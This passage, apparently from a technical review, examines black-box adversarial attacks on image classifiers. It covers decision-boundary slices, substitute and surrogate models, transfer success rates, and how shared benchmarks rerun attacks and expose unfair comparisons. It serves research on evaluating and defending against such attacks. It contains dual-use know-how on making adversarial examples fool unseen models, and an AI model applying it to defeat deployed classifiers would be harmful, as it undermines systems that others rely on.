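A = #{(a, b): T(x + au + bv) = S(x + au + bv)} / #{(a, b)}.

The boundaries are the lines where the colour changes. The procedure needs only labels, so it also works for a target with label-based access, but every grid point requires a query. With 2,500 points per slice, eight slices would use up the 20,000 queries that Zhang and colleagues allowed on MNIST. Researchers who own the target can classify the grid on their own machine but should report these classifications separately from the attack's query budget.

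The range of a and b determines whether the slice shows anything an attack could reach. On CIFAR at 8/255, an attack can move an image by an L2 distance of at most about 1.7. If the axes run from −50 to 50, every image the attack can reach falls within a dot at the centre. Some grid points may also have pixel values below 0 or above 1. Clipping them bends the slice, so it's better to leave them as they are and outline the part of the grid that contains valid images.

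### Slices along a gradient

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) computed slices for five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. All five are pre-trained surrogates that they downloaded. The slices start from a photograph of an anemone fish and extend along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it.

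All five models classified the fish correctly only in a region around the centre, and the edges of these regions closely matched across models. For all five, the region was narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. It was also narrow in the opposite direction, even though moving the image that way should raise the probability of the correct class. Liu and colleagues explain that the gradient changes quickly as the image moves, so the original direction soon stops raising that probability.

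This agreement suggests why untargeted examples transfer. An image that leaves VGG-16's region along this gradient has usually left the other models' regions too, or is close to leaving them. VGG-16's region also had a small hole near the photograph, where VGG-16 was wrong and the other models were right. An attack that stops in such a hole changes the image very little but fools only VGG-16.

Liu and colleagues' transfer tests on 100 images fit both observations. The researchers measure the size of a change by its root mean square over all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255. An ε of 8/255 would allow a change of at most 8 on this scale.

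| Change to the image | Size | Images that fool another model |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised on one model, small | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0% to 16% |
| Optimised on one model, large | 22.5 to 23.8 | 61% to 95% |
| Random noise | 23.6 | 14% to 33% |

The small changes always fooled the model used to make them but rarely fooled another, which is what would happen if the attack had stopped in a hole. But we can't confirm from the table that holes are the reason, because an image just past the edge of VGG-16's region might still be just inside another model's. Computing slices for the images that failed to transfer could separate the two explanations.

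The slices also help explain why targeted attacks rarely transfer. Far from the photograph, even the three ResNets predicted different classes. Each model's slice contained only 9 to 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so an attacker who moves within it can't reach the rest. Targeted versions of the one-step gradient attacks are even more limited, because they search along a single line. When the plain gradient version used a single model, at most 2% of its examples were classified as the chosen class, even by that model.

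One slice can also give a wrong impression of how often different networks make the same mistake. Over the 100 images, when a one-step attack on VGG-16 fooled two models, they chose the same wrong class only 13% to 35% of the time. Yet all three ResNets first mistook the fish for an orange when its image was moved along the gradient.

Liu and colleagues also measured the angles between the models' gradients. The average cosine was between 0.01 and 0.04 for every pair, and they describe the gradients as almost orthogonal. This doesn't necessarily conflict with boundaries that line up, because a cosine of 0.02 isn't negligible in so many dimensions. These networks normally take images with 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√150,528 ≈ 0.003, positive or negative. At a cosine of 0.02, a step along another model's gradient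 raises the loss about 2% as fast as a step along the model's own gradient, but several times as fast as a typical random step. Gradients also describe the loss only very near the photograph, and the boundaries may be farther away.

For a second slice, Liu and colleagues made a targeted example on four of the models together, leaving out ResNet-101, and used the direction from the photograph to this example. The four models' regions for the chosen class matched well, as expected, because the attack had searched for a place where all four would predict it. The informative result is that ResNet-101 also had a region for this class, much smaller but with almost the same centre.

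The transfer tests are consistent with this. A fifth model assigned the chosen class to 11% to 46% of the examples made on four others, compared with at most 5% of examples with similarly sized perturbations made on one model. Liu and colleagues also tested Clarifai, a commercial image service whose model and training data they didn't know. They subjectively judged that it gave a label close to the chosen class to 18% of the examples made on four models, compared with 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone.

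### Slices through three images

The other common slice passes through three real images instead of following a gradient. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, used it to test whether retraining a network from different random weights gives the same boundaries. They defined each plane by three randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images. For each pair of models, they classified 2,500 points on each of 500 planes and computed the share of points on which the models agreed.

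These results are for pairs of networks with the same architecture and training data, trained with SGD, a standard optimiser. The MLP-Mixer network cuts images into patches, as a ViT does, but processes them more simply.

| Architecture | Agreement between training runs | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.74% | 95.30% |
| VGG-19 | 80.92% | 93.13% |
| ViT | 75.13% | 75.49% |
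| MLP-Mixer | 66.51% | 82.04% |

Two ResNet-18 networks that each classify about 95% of test images correctly still disagree on 16% of the points between training images. Accuracy doesn't predict agreement well, because the MLP-Mixer was more accurate than the ViT but less consistent.

The table gives a reference level for judging substitutes. If the target is a ResNet-18 and a substitute agrees with it on 80% of such points, the substitute is nearly as close to the target as a second ResNet-18 trained on the same images. Without this comparison, a substitute with 80% agreement could look like a poor copy. The reference level also depends on the optimiser, with agreement between ResNet-18 runs ranging from 79.81% to 87.22%.

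Somepalli and colleagues call their score "intersection over union", but their formula divides by the total number of grid points. If the models agree on m of N points, a true intersection over union would be m/(2N − m), because the union of the two sets of labelled points has 2N − m members. The ResNet-18 score would then be 72% instead of 84%. A paper that reports an agreement score should therefore give the formula.

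The convolutional networks had very similar decision regions. The regions of the ViT, the MLP-Mixer and a plain fully connected network differed from these and from each other. This supports the suggestion that the ViT in the KOEnsAttack tests resisted the attack partly because both substitutes were convolutional.

One experiment in the study resembles substitute training. It trained student networks on the outputs of a finished teacher network, which is called distillation, and trained other networks with the same design and starting weights in the ordinary way. In almost every combination, the student agreed with the teacher more than the ordinarily trained network did. Learning from a model's outputs therefore brings the boundaries closer, as substitute attacks assume. But the students weren't limited to synthetic images or a query budget, and the study didn't measure whether adversarial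 examples transferred better.

The planes have to pass near real images. When Somepalli and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the three images or replaced them with random values, the predictions across each plane became nearly uniform. DenseNet, for instance, classified all the random images they show as birds. If two models each predict a single class on such a plane, they agree either everywhere or nowhere on it, whatever their boundaries look like elsewhere. When a target gives nearly every noise image the same label, those labels also contain almost no information about its boundaries, which may be why substitutes trained on noise learn so little.

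### Which plane suits an attack

A slice through three images covers a much larger area than an attack can reach. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two random images are typically about √(2 × 3,072) × 0.25 ≈ 20 apart. An attack at 8/255 moves an image by at most 1.7, and a circle of that radius around one of the three images covers only about 2% of the slice. The agreement score therefore depends mostly on points that no attack can reach. The attack's direction will also almost certainly point out of the plane.

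A slice for studying transfer should instead follow the attack. If x′ is the adversarial example made on the substitute, u can be the direction from x to x′, with a random or second gradient direction as v. The slice then contains the exact image that the attacker sends to the target, and it can suggest why that image failed:

- The target's boundary may lie just beyond x′, so a slightly larger ε would have worked.
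- It may be nowhere near, which means the substitute gave a bad direction.
- The substitute may have a hole around x′ that the target doesn't have.

Even this slice shows only two dimensions, while the adversarial region that Tramèr and colleagues found has about 25. Two models could therefore match on one slice and differ in many of the other directions that an attack might use.

### Two models that look identical on a slice

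A slice can be badly misleading. Suppose, for example, that an image has only three values, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The target predicts "positive" if x₁ > 0, and the substitute does so if x₁ + 3x₃ > 0.

On the slice x₃ = 0, the substitute's rule matches the target's, so the two panels are identical and the agreement is 100%.

Now attack the substitute from the point (1, 0, 0). Its boundary is the plane x₁ + 3x₃ = 0, and the shortest distance to it is

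|1 + 3 · 0| / √(1² + 3²) = 1/√10 ≈ 0.316.

The shortest step to the substitute's boundary ends at (0.9, 0, −0.3), and going slightly further fools the substitute. But this lowers x₁ only from 1 to 0.9, so the target still predicts "positive". Fooling the target by moving in this direction would take a step of √10 ≈ 3.16, ten times as long. A direct attack on the target would need a step of 1.

An FGSM attack fails in the same way. It lowers x₁ and x₃ by ε each, which fools the substitute when ε exceeds 0.25 but the target only when ε exceeds 1.

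A slice along the substitute's gradient would have revealed the problem. With u = (1, 0, 3)/√10, v = (0, 1, 0), and a and b running from −1 to 1, the substitute changes its prediction at a = −0.316, while the target's prediction stays the same across the whole slice. The two models agree on 66% of this slice, although they agreed on every point of the first one.

Some MNIST pixels behave like x₃. The corners of the images are almost always black, so they are black at every point of a plane through three digits. Such a plane can't show how either model reacts to brighter corners. But an attack can brighten them by ε, and a substitute with large weights there will direct the attack towards changes that may not affect the target.

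The opposite error is also possible. On CIFAR-10, DFME with 4 million queries and Zhang and colleagues' attack with 60,000 both had success rates of about 98%. But DFME's substitute classified only 43.9% of test images correctly, compared with 61.9% for theirs. If the target was about 94% accurate, as a ResNet-34 usually is on this dataset, DFME's substitute must have disagreed with it on at least half of the test images. The two substitutes would probably have had very different agreement scores.

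### Finding a collapsed substitute

Slices are more reliable for showing that training has failed. When Zhang and colleagues tracked DaST's training, the substitute's accuracy hovered around 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. A substitute could score this by predicting one class for every image or by predicting all ten classes with no relation to what the images show. Slices through real images would show a single block of colour in the first case and several regions in the wrong places in the second.

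Knowing how the substitute fails helps in repairing the attack. A substitute that predicts a single class suggests that the generator is producing images that the target mostly labels the same way. Decision regions in the wrong places suggest that the substitute has learned the target's labels on images unlike the real ones.

Somepalli and colleagues' fragmentation score could detect some of these failures automatically. It is the average number of connected regions per slice, taken over 1,000 slices. A substitute that predicts one class everywhere scores exactly 1. A very high score is also a warning sign. In their tests, a narrow ResNet-18 trained with 20% of its labels wrong had many small regions that changed from one training run to the next. A score close to the target's doesn't show that the regions are in the right places, though, so researchers would still need the agreement score.

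### Reporting a slice

Researchers who choose a slice after looking at many can find one that supports almost any claim. They should therefore fix the images and the rule for choosing directions before computing anything. For example, they could use the first 500 test images that the target classifies correctly, with u pointing towards the PGD example. The paper can then print the slices with the lowest, median and highest agreement instead of the most attractive one.

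Papers that report average agreement should also report how much it varies between planes. Somepalli and colleagues classified 1.25 million points for each pair of models, but neighbouring points nearly always have the same class, so the real sample is the 500 planes. If agreement varied between planes with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of the average would be 15/√500 ≈ 0.7 percentage points. Treating all 1.25 million points as independent would give about 0.04. Their table doesn't include the spread, so it's unclear, for instance, whether VGG-19's scores of 81.19% with one optimiser and 80.92% with another really differ. Papers should also report the spread between separately trained substitutes.

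For untargeted attacks, the share of matching labels isn't quite the right quantity. If the substitute mistakes a cat for a dog and the target mistakes it for a frog, the labels differ but the attack has succeeded. A more suitable figure uses only the points within reach of the attack that the substitute gets wrong:

C = #{S(p) ≠ y and T(p) ≠ y} / #{S(p) ≠ y},

where p is a grid point and y is the true class. In the three-value example, C is 0 on the slice along the substitute's gradient, which correctly predicts that the attack fails. On the slice x₃ = 0 it is 1, so this figure doesn't make up for a badly chosen plane.

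Benchmarks could also check whether agreement is related to attack success. The 15 substitutes that Wang and colleagues trained against one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to compare architectures in the DST paper would suit this, because their success rates differ widely. With the saved models, researchers could compute A and C for each substitute and see whether attacks succeed more often with the substitutes that agree more with the target. If they don't, the closer boundaries in the drawings probably don't explain why some of these attacks work better than others.

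## What shared benchmarks found when attacks were rerun together

Most of the scores compared so far come from papers that introduce an attack, where the same researchers also ran the baselines. In a shared benchmark, researchers put many attacks into one code base and run them all on the same images and targets. They therefore have to settle choices that single papers often leave unstated.

Four benchmarks have rerun black-box attacks together. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced TA-Bench, which covers only transfer attacks. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) added query-based attacks, and a journal version followed in 2025. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that combine several surrogates with a few queries. The most recent is *Devling into Adversarial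 Transferability on Image Classification*, a February 2026 review by Xiaosen Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind DST.

| | TA-Bench | BlackboxBench | TransferBench | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | over 30 | 29 query-based, 30 transfer | 15 | over 100 |
| Datasets | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Targets | 10, plus 15 for a second check | up to 17 per dataset | 11 | 8 ordinary networks, 5 defences |
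| Main things held equal | images, ε, 100 steps | images, targets, attack pipeline | surrogates, query budget | images, ε, 10 steps (300 if targeted) |

BlackboxBench is the largest by number of tests. Zheng and colleagues count 14,950 evaluations, each of which is one attack run on one target in one setting. Of these, 630 are for attacks that query the target for labels, 988 are for attacks that query it for probabilities, and 13,332 are for transfer attacks. Transfer attacks make up almost nine tenths of the total because each one runs from four or five surrogates against many targets. Every transfer attack goes through the same pipeline of transforming the image, computing a gradient, choosing a direction and taking a step, so two attacks differ only in the part that their inventors changed.

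Zheng and colleagues also checked whether 1,000 ImageNet images are enough. They drew five random sets with one image per class. The attacks ranked in the same order on each set, and their scores varied little.

Li and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet images that all ten main targets classify correctly. They report the targets' accuracy on the altered images, so an attack's success rate is 100% minus that accuracy. They also kept each target's normal preprocessing, which earlier papers often skipped. A ResNet-50, for example, resizes a picture to 256 × 256 and keeps only the central 224 × 224. For BIM run on a ResNet-50 surrogate, keeping the preprocessing lowered the average success rate from 13.84% to 12.21%.

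### A stronger optimiser changes the winner

TA-Bench's clearest reversals come from changing the white-box attack. Papers on transfer usually test a new idea on top of plain BIM or BIM with momentum. Li and colleagues searched for a stronger combination, and theirs adds noise to the image, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and applies momentum at every step. They then reran the published methods with both the usual baseline and this combination.

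Four of those methods retrain the surrogate to make its adversarial examples transfer better. RFA uses adversarial training. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that an attack pushes images away from the distribution of normal ones. LGV fine-tunes at a high learning rate and collects several models along the way, and MoreBayesian samples several models from an approximate probability distribution over the weights. These are the untargeted success rates from a ResNet-50, averaged over nine targets at ε = 8/255:

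| Surrogate | Plain BIM | Combined optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 12.21% | 64.30% |
| RFA | 52.51% | 57.00% |
| DRA | 51.45% | 48.90% |
| MoreBayesian | 36.60% | 72.91% |
| LGV | 25.16% | 68.18% |

RFA and DRA look like the best ways to train a surrogate by a wide margin when the attack uses plain BIM. With the combined optimiser, they do worse than a ResNet-50 without retraining. DRA also does slightly worse in absolute terms than it did with BIM, and the two methods that came last with BIM now lead.

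The other benchmarks fit this pattern. Zheng and colleagues, who build on plain BIM, also found DRA ahead of MoreBayesian (which they call the Bayesian attack) in untargeted attacks with an L∞ bound. The 2026 review uses BIM with momentum and reports 86.4% for DRA and 74.1% for the Bayesian attack. The review's larger perturbation bound may contribute to DRA's lead. It allows 16/255, twice TA-Bench's limit, and Zheng and colleagues found that DRA needs a larger bound than most methods to do well.

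The same four researchers created MoreBayesian and TA-Bench, so this benchmark also has inventors testing their own attack. The result for MoreBayesian has some outside support, since Zheng and colleagues ranked it above DRA in the other three of their four settings.

Methods that change how the attacker computes the gradient lost their advantage too when used with the combined optimiser. NAA, which attacks the internal features that matter most to the prediction, was the best of them with plain BIM, raising the average success rate over ten surrogates from 8.42% to 27.35%. With the combined optimiser, the success rate was 57.58% without NAA and 57.40% with it. FIA, a similar method, raised the success rate by 11.5 points with plain BIM but lowered it by 11.7 with the combined optimiser. Poor tuning is unlikely to be the main reason, because Li and colleagues tuned each method's settings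 on 500 separate images.

Some methods still helped, including SGM, which gives more weight to the gradient that flows through a network's shortcut connections, and two methods designed for transformers.

The choice of targets can also reverse which substitute looks better. With SGM and the combined optimiser, examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-19 97.28% of the time and Inception-v3 92.08%, compared with 71.68% and 63.60% for examples made on a ViT. Tests on only these two older targets would favour the ResNet. Across nine targets, including newer convolutional networks and transformers, the ViT had the higher overall success rate, 71.20% to 68.03%.

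### Counting the gradients

Some methods do better because they use more computation. Variance tuning (VT) corrects each gradient by how much it varies nearby. It does this by averaging the gradient over random points near the current image, which takes 20 gradient computations per step instead of one. Li and colleagues compared VT with a plain attack that adds the same kind of noise and averages the same number of gradients. They built similar baselines for two other methods, IR and TAIG. On average, all three published methods did worse than their baselines. These results suggest that most of VT's gain comes from the averaging rather than the correction.

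The 2026 review's table of gradient-based attacks lists them roughly by date. The VT version of BIM with momentum has an average success rate of 52.7%, and ten of the 21 attacks listed after it score lower. One of them, AI-FGTM (36.3%), scores lower than even BIM with momentum alone (38.3%). Xiaosen Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparisons in the original papers were unfair because they left out stronger baselines.

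They are probably right about the missing baselines, but their own comparison gives each attack the same number of steps, even though some attacks compute far more gradients per step. Ten steps of VT take about 200 gradient computations, compared with ten for a simpler attack. An attack that loses to VT in this comparison might still be the better choice for an attacker with little time. Rankings also changed when Suya and colleagues gave attacks equal runtime.

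### Does refining an ensemble with queries help?

TransferBench tests a family of attacks that sits between pure transfer and pure querying. The attacker has m pre-trained surrogates S₁ to S_m and gives each a weight wᵢ. The attack then alternates between two steps:

1. Find the allowed change δ that makes the weighted loss Σᵢ wᵢ · ℓ(Sᵢ(x + δ)) as small as possible, where ℓ is small when a model makes the mistake the attacker wants.
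2. Send x + δ to the target and use the answer to adjust the weights, or some other setting of the ensemble, before trying again.

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) introduced BASES, which adjusts the weight given to each of 20 surrogate models. The paper reported that targeted attacks succeeded after three queries on average, at least 30 times fewer than existing methods needed.

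Brau and colleagues retested eight such attacks, whose original papers had used between three and 20 surrogates. They saw three flaws in the earlier tests: surrogates that resembled the target, targets without defences, and no check on whether the queries did anything useful. Their benchmark addresses all three. The surrogates come from the same family of architectures as the target in the homogeneous scenario and from other families in the heterogeneous one. In the robust scenario, the target is a defended model. The benchmark has 17 settings across two datasets according to the paper's abstract, but 16 according to the project's website. Every attack gets the same query budget.

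The most important baseline is the naive average, which keeps all surrogates equally weighted and uses queries only to check whether the current image fools the target. On their poster, Brau and colleagues report that refinement never improved on this baseline and that checking alone did better. Success depended mostly on which surrogates the attacker had and fell sharply when they came from other families.

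The baseline is strong because the attacker can check several attempts against the target. If one attempt fools the target 30% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing from the failures. Attempts on the same image aren't independent, so the real gain is smaller. But comparing a five-query attack with a single transfer attempt can easily make gains from the extra attempts look like gains from refinement.

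This contradicts the earlier papers' explanation more than their measurements. BASES may well need only three queries on average when it has 20 surrogates similar to the target. If so, the attack must have succeeded on many images on the first or second try, before the weights had changed much. TransferBench disputes that adjusting the weights explains the low query count, and that the attack would do as well with fewer or less similar surrogates.

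The BlackboxBench and TransferBench results are compatible, although they seem to conflict, because the benchmarks use different baselines. In BlackboxBench, the best probability-based attacks combine queries with surrogates, which Zheng and colleagues call the most promising direction. These attacks are mostly compared with methods that have no surrogates, so their lead includes the benefit of having surrogates at all. TransferBench gives the baseline the same surrogates, as Suya and colleagues did with Hybrid-Square.

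Plain averaging also holds up in attacks that make no queries. The 2026 review compares several ways to combine four surrogates, including the simple average that Liu and colleagues used in 2016. Its overall scores cover 13 models, but four of those are the surrogates themselves, which nearly every attack fools almost every time. The last column leaves them out:

| Attack | All 13 models | The nine other models |
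|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 52.6% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 51.7% |
| CWA | 59.7% | 43.2% |
| Bayesian attack | 74.1% | 63.0% |

AdaEA, SVRE, SMER and CWA all adjust the weights or gradients of the surrogates. None clearly beats the simple average, and CWA does much worse. The review nevertheless concludes that all four methods outperform plain ensembles, which its own results don't support. BlackboxBench also found averaging ahead of CWA in one case. When Zheng and colleagues combined ensembles with SIA, the best image-transformation attack in their tests, averaging the models' outputs gave 78.5% and CWA gave 77.1%.

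### The review's causes of unfair comparison

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* sorts attacks into six categories, according to whether they change the gradient, the input image, the loss function, the surrogate or the ensemble, or train a generator. Across its tables and closing discussion, it names these causes of unfair comparison:

- **Missing baselines.** Besides the attacks that lose to VT, seven of the 15 image-transformation attacks listed after DEM, an early one, score below its 68.1%.
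- **Comparing across categories.** Several image-transformation attacks had only gradient-based attacks as rivals in their original papers. Transformation attacks tend to score higher, so this makes a new one look good without showing that it beats its own kind.
- **Too few kinds of target.** TIM, which shifts the image, lowers the success rate of BIM with momentum on the transformer Swin from 28.1% to 19.0%. On DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, it raises it from 13.3% to 32.3%.
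- **Old weights.** The torchvision library has replaced the weights of its ResNet models with more robust ones, so two papers can attack different networks under one name.
- **Images that were never saved.** Researchers often test adversarial examples as decimal numbers, but a real attacker usually sends an image file.
- **Unreported computing cost.** Many recent attacks average gradients over several copies of each image.

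The review's tables support the first three. For the other three, it gives recommendations but doesn't measure how much they matter. Rounding to whole brightness levels probably has little effect at the review's bound of 16/255, because it changes each value by at most half a level. Saving as a JPEG could matter more, because compression removes fine detail, which may include part of the perturbation.

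The review's scores have a weakness missing from its list. It calculates success rate as a share of all altered images. Against its adversarially trained target, almost every weak attack scores about 40%. Plain BIM gets 39.7%, even though it transfers worse than almost anything else in the table, and the lowest score for any untargeted attack is 38.4%. In targeted attacks on the same model, nearly all the scores are between 0% and 0.3%. The model probably misclassifies somewhat under 40% of the images before they are altered. If so, BIM with momentum, at 40.6%, achieves very little against it.

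Including the surrogates when averaging scores across models can reverse a comparison. In the review's targeted ensemble tests, the simple-average ensemble scores 26.2% overall and SVRE scores 9.6%. On the nine models outside the usual four surrogates, the simple-average ensemble scores 0.3% and SVRE scores 3.9%.

### Faults in the white-box attack

Errors in attack code can also distort a benchmark's results. AttackBench, a 2025 benchmark of white-box attacks, tested 102 implementations and found that some were faulty and others performed worse than they should. These problems can affect substitute-based attacks too, because researchers usually attack the substitute with code from a library of such implementations.

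A fault in the attack library can be mistaken for a poor substitute. If the library is written for pixel values from 0 to 255 but is given values from 0 to 1, or if it returns the last image it tried when an earlier one would have worked, the attack fails on the target however well the substitute copies it. When every method in a comparison uses the same faulty code, the ranking may stay the same, but a fault can also affect some substitutes more than others. When two papers use different libraries, the code is another possible reason for gaps like the 24 points between DaST's published scores.

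Researchers can catch many of these faults with little extra work by reporting how often the attack fools the substitute itself. An iterative attack on an undefended substitute should succeed almost every time. In the 2026 review, plain BIM fooled its own ResNet-50 substitute 99.6% of the time. A success rate of 60% in the same test would be a sign of a bug, a bad step size or a substitute with unusable gradients.

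An attack that passes this check doesn't necessarily transfer well. One-step FGSM fooled the same ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time, but its examples fooled a VGG-16 54.6% of the time, compared with 36.5% for BIM's. The best implementation in a white-box benchmark is therefore a sensible tool for testing a substitute, but researchers still have to compare several attacks on the target.

### Where the trained substitutes are missing

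None of these benchmarks tests an attack that trains a substitute from scratch on the target's outputs, as DaST and DST do. Li and colleagues use the term "substitute model", but their attacker knows only the target's training data. The surrogates are ready-made networks, which RFA, DRA, LGV and MoreBayesian retrain on that data. BlackboxBench defines transfer attacks as working without any contact with the target. Its query-based attacks use the target's outputs to guide the search for an adversarial image, not to train a substitute. TransferBench comes closer because its attacks adapt to the target, but they start with several trained classifiers.

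The review includes two methods that train a surrogate on the outputs of a model other than the target. Model Alignment fine-tunes the surrogate to agree with a separately trained "witness" model, and Dark Surrogate Model trains a new network with an existing one as its teacher. Model Alignment reached 63.6% on the 12 models other than its ResNet-50 surrogate, compared with 33.1% for BIM with momentum on an ordinary ResNet-50. Matching another model's outputs can apparently improve transfer to models not used in the training, so a trained substitute's success doesn't prove that it has copied its target.

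Of these findings, the one about the optimiser applies most directly to substitute training. Papers on substitute training use FGSM, BIM or PGD unchanged, and TA-Bench shows that a ranking of training methods can depend on that choice. Someone with the saved substitutes from DaST, DST and competing methods could generate new adversarial examples with a stronger optimiser, without any new training queries. If the substitutes then all performed alike, the differences reported with BIM would matter less to an attacker.

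Matched baselines can also be used here. The equivalent of TransferBench's naive average would be an attack that uses a pre-trained surrogate and can check several candidate images on the target, with the same total number of queries as the substitute needed for training.

The attack rankings don't carry over to an attacker without data. SIA may lead among untargeted transfer attacks in BlackboxBench, but BlackboxBench didn't run it on a network trained on synthetic images with noisy gradients. The advice to use a transformer as the substitute doesn't carry over either. Li and colleagues downloaded theirs fully trained, whereas an attacker without data would have to train one on generated images, and transformers usually need more training data than convolutional networks.

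TransferBench found that using queries to adjust the ensemble weights of 20 already trained classifiers doesn't help. These adjustments can change very little of what the ensemble has learned, whereas training a network on millions of answers can change all of it. The result is therefore no evidence that substitute training is useless, especially when the attacker has no suitable classifier to begin with.

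BlackboxBench does offer one measure that would suit trained substitutes. Zheng and colleagues tested 144 pairs of surrogate and target and found that the type of architecture predicted transfer poorly. For example, attacks transferred well between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer. Adversarial divergence, which measures how much the perturbations that work on one model differ from those that work on another, was a better predictor. They suggest that an attacker who can query the target could fine-tune a surrogate to reduce this divergence, though they didn't try it. For a benchmark of substitutes, adversarial divergence would be a more relevant measure of copying than accuracy on ordinary images.

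### What a shared benchmark can get wrong

Fixing a setting makes scores comparable but favours the methods that suit it. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks with momentum get worse when they run for too many steps, so the review's use of ten steps may favour them. The choice of surrogate also favours some methods over others. With plain BIM in TA-Bench, FIA beat NAA by 31.52% to 29.66% when the surrogate was a ResNet-50, but NAA won by 34.96% to 23.94% when it was a ViT. A benchmark that used only ResNet-50 would have ranked FIA higher, although NAA was ahead with eight of the ten surrogates.

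A public leaderboard also encourages tuning. BlackboxBench's transfer tests and the 2026 review use the same 1,000 ImageNet-style images, which date from a 2017 competition, and anyone can adjust an attack until it does well on them. Even without tuning, luck tends to inflate the top score in a long table. If 100 equally good attacks each had an independent standard error of 1.6 points, the best score would be about 4 points too high on average. The real figure is probably lower because testing all the attacks on the same images makes their errors less independent.

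Testing on new targets partly guards against tuning attacks to a benchmark's own networks. Li and colleagues tuned their methods on the ten main networks and then tested them on 15 others. The conclusions held, except that a different attack, LinBP run on ConvNeXt, ranked first. A benchmark could go further by keeping some targets secret, which would also let it limit how often each group submits.

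Benchmark targets also become outdated. If a benchmark keeps its original weights, new scores remain comparable with old ones but apply to networks that fewer people use. If it follows the library's current defaults, as the review recommends, an attack can drop several places in the ranking even though its code hasn't changed. Defended targets make the problem worse, since Djilani and colleagues found that the best set-up against an ordinary network can be a poor one against a robust network. A benchmark could preserve the comparison by keeping the old targets, adding new ones under a dated version number, and rerunning the leading attacks on both. Substitutes trained on a target's answers would have to be retrained for each new target.
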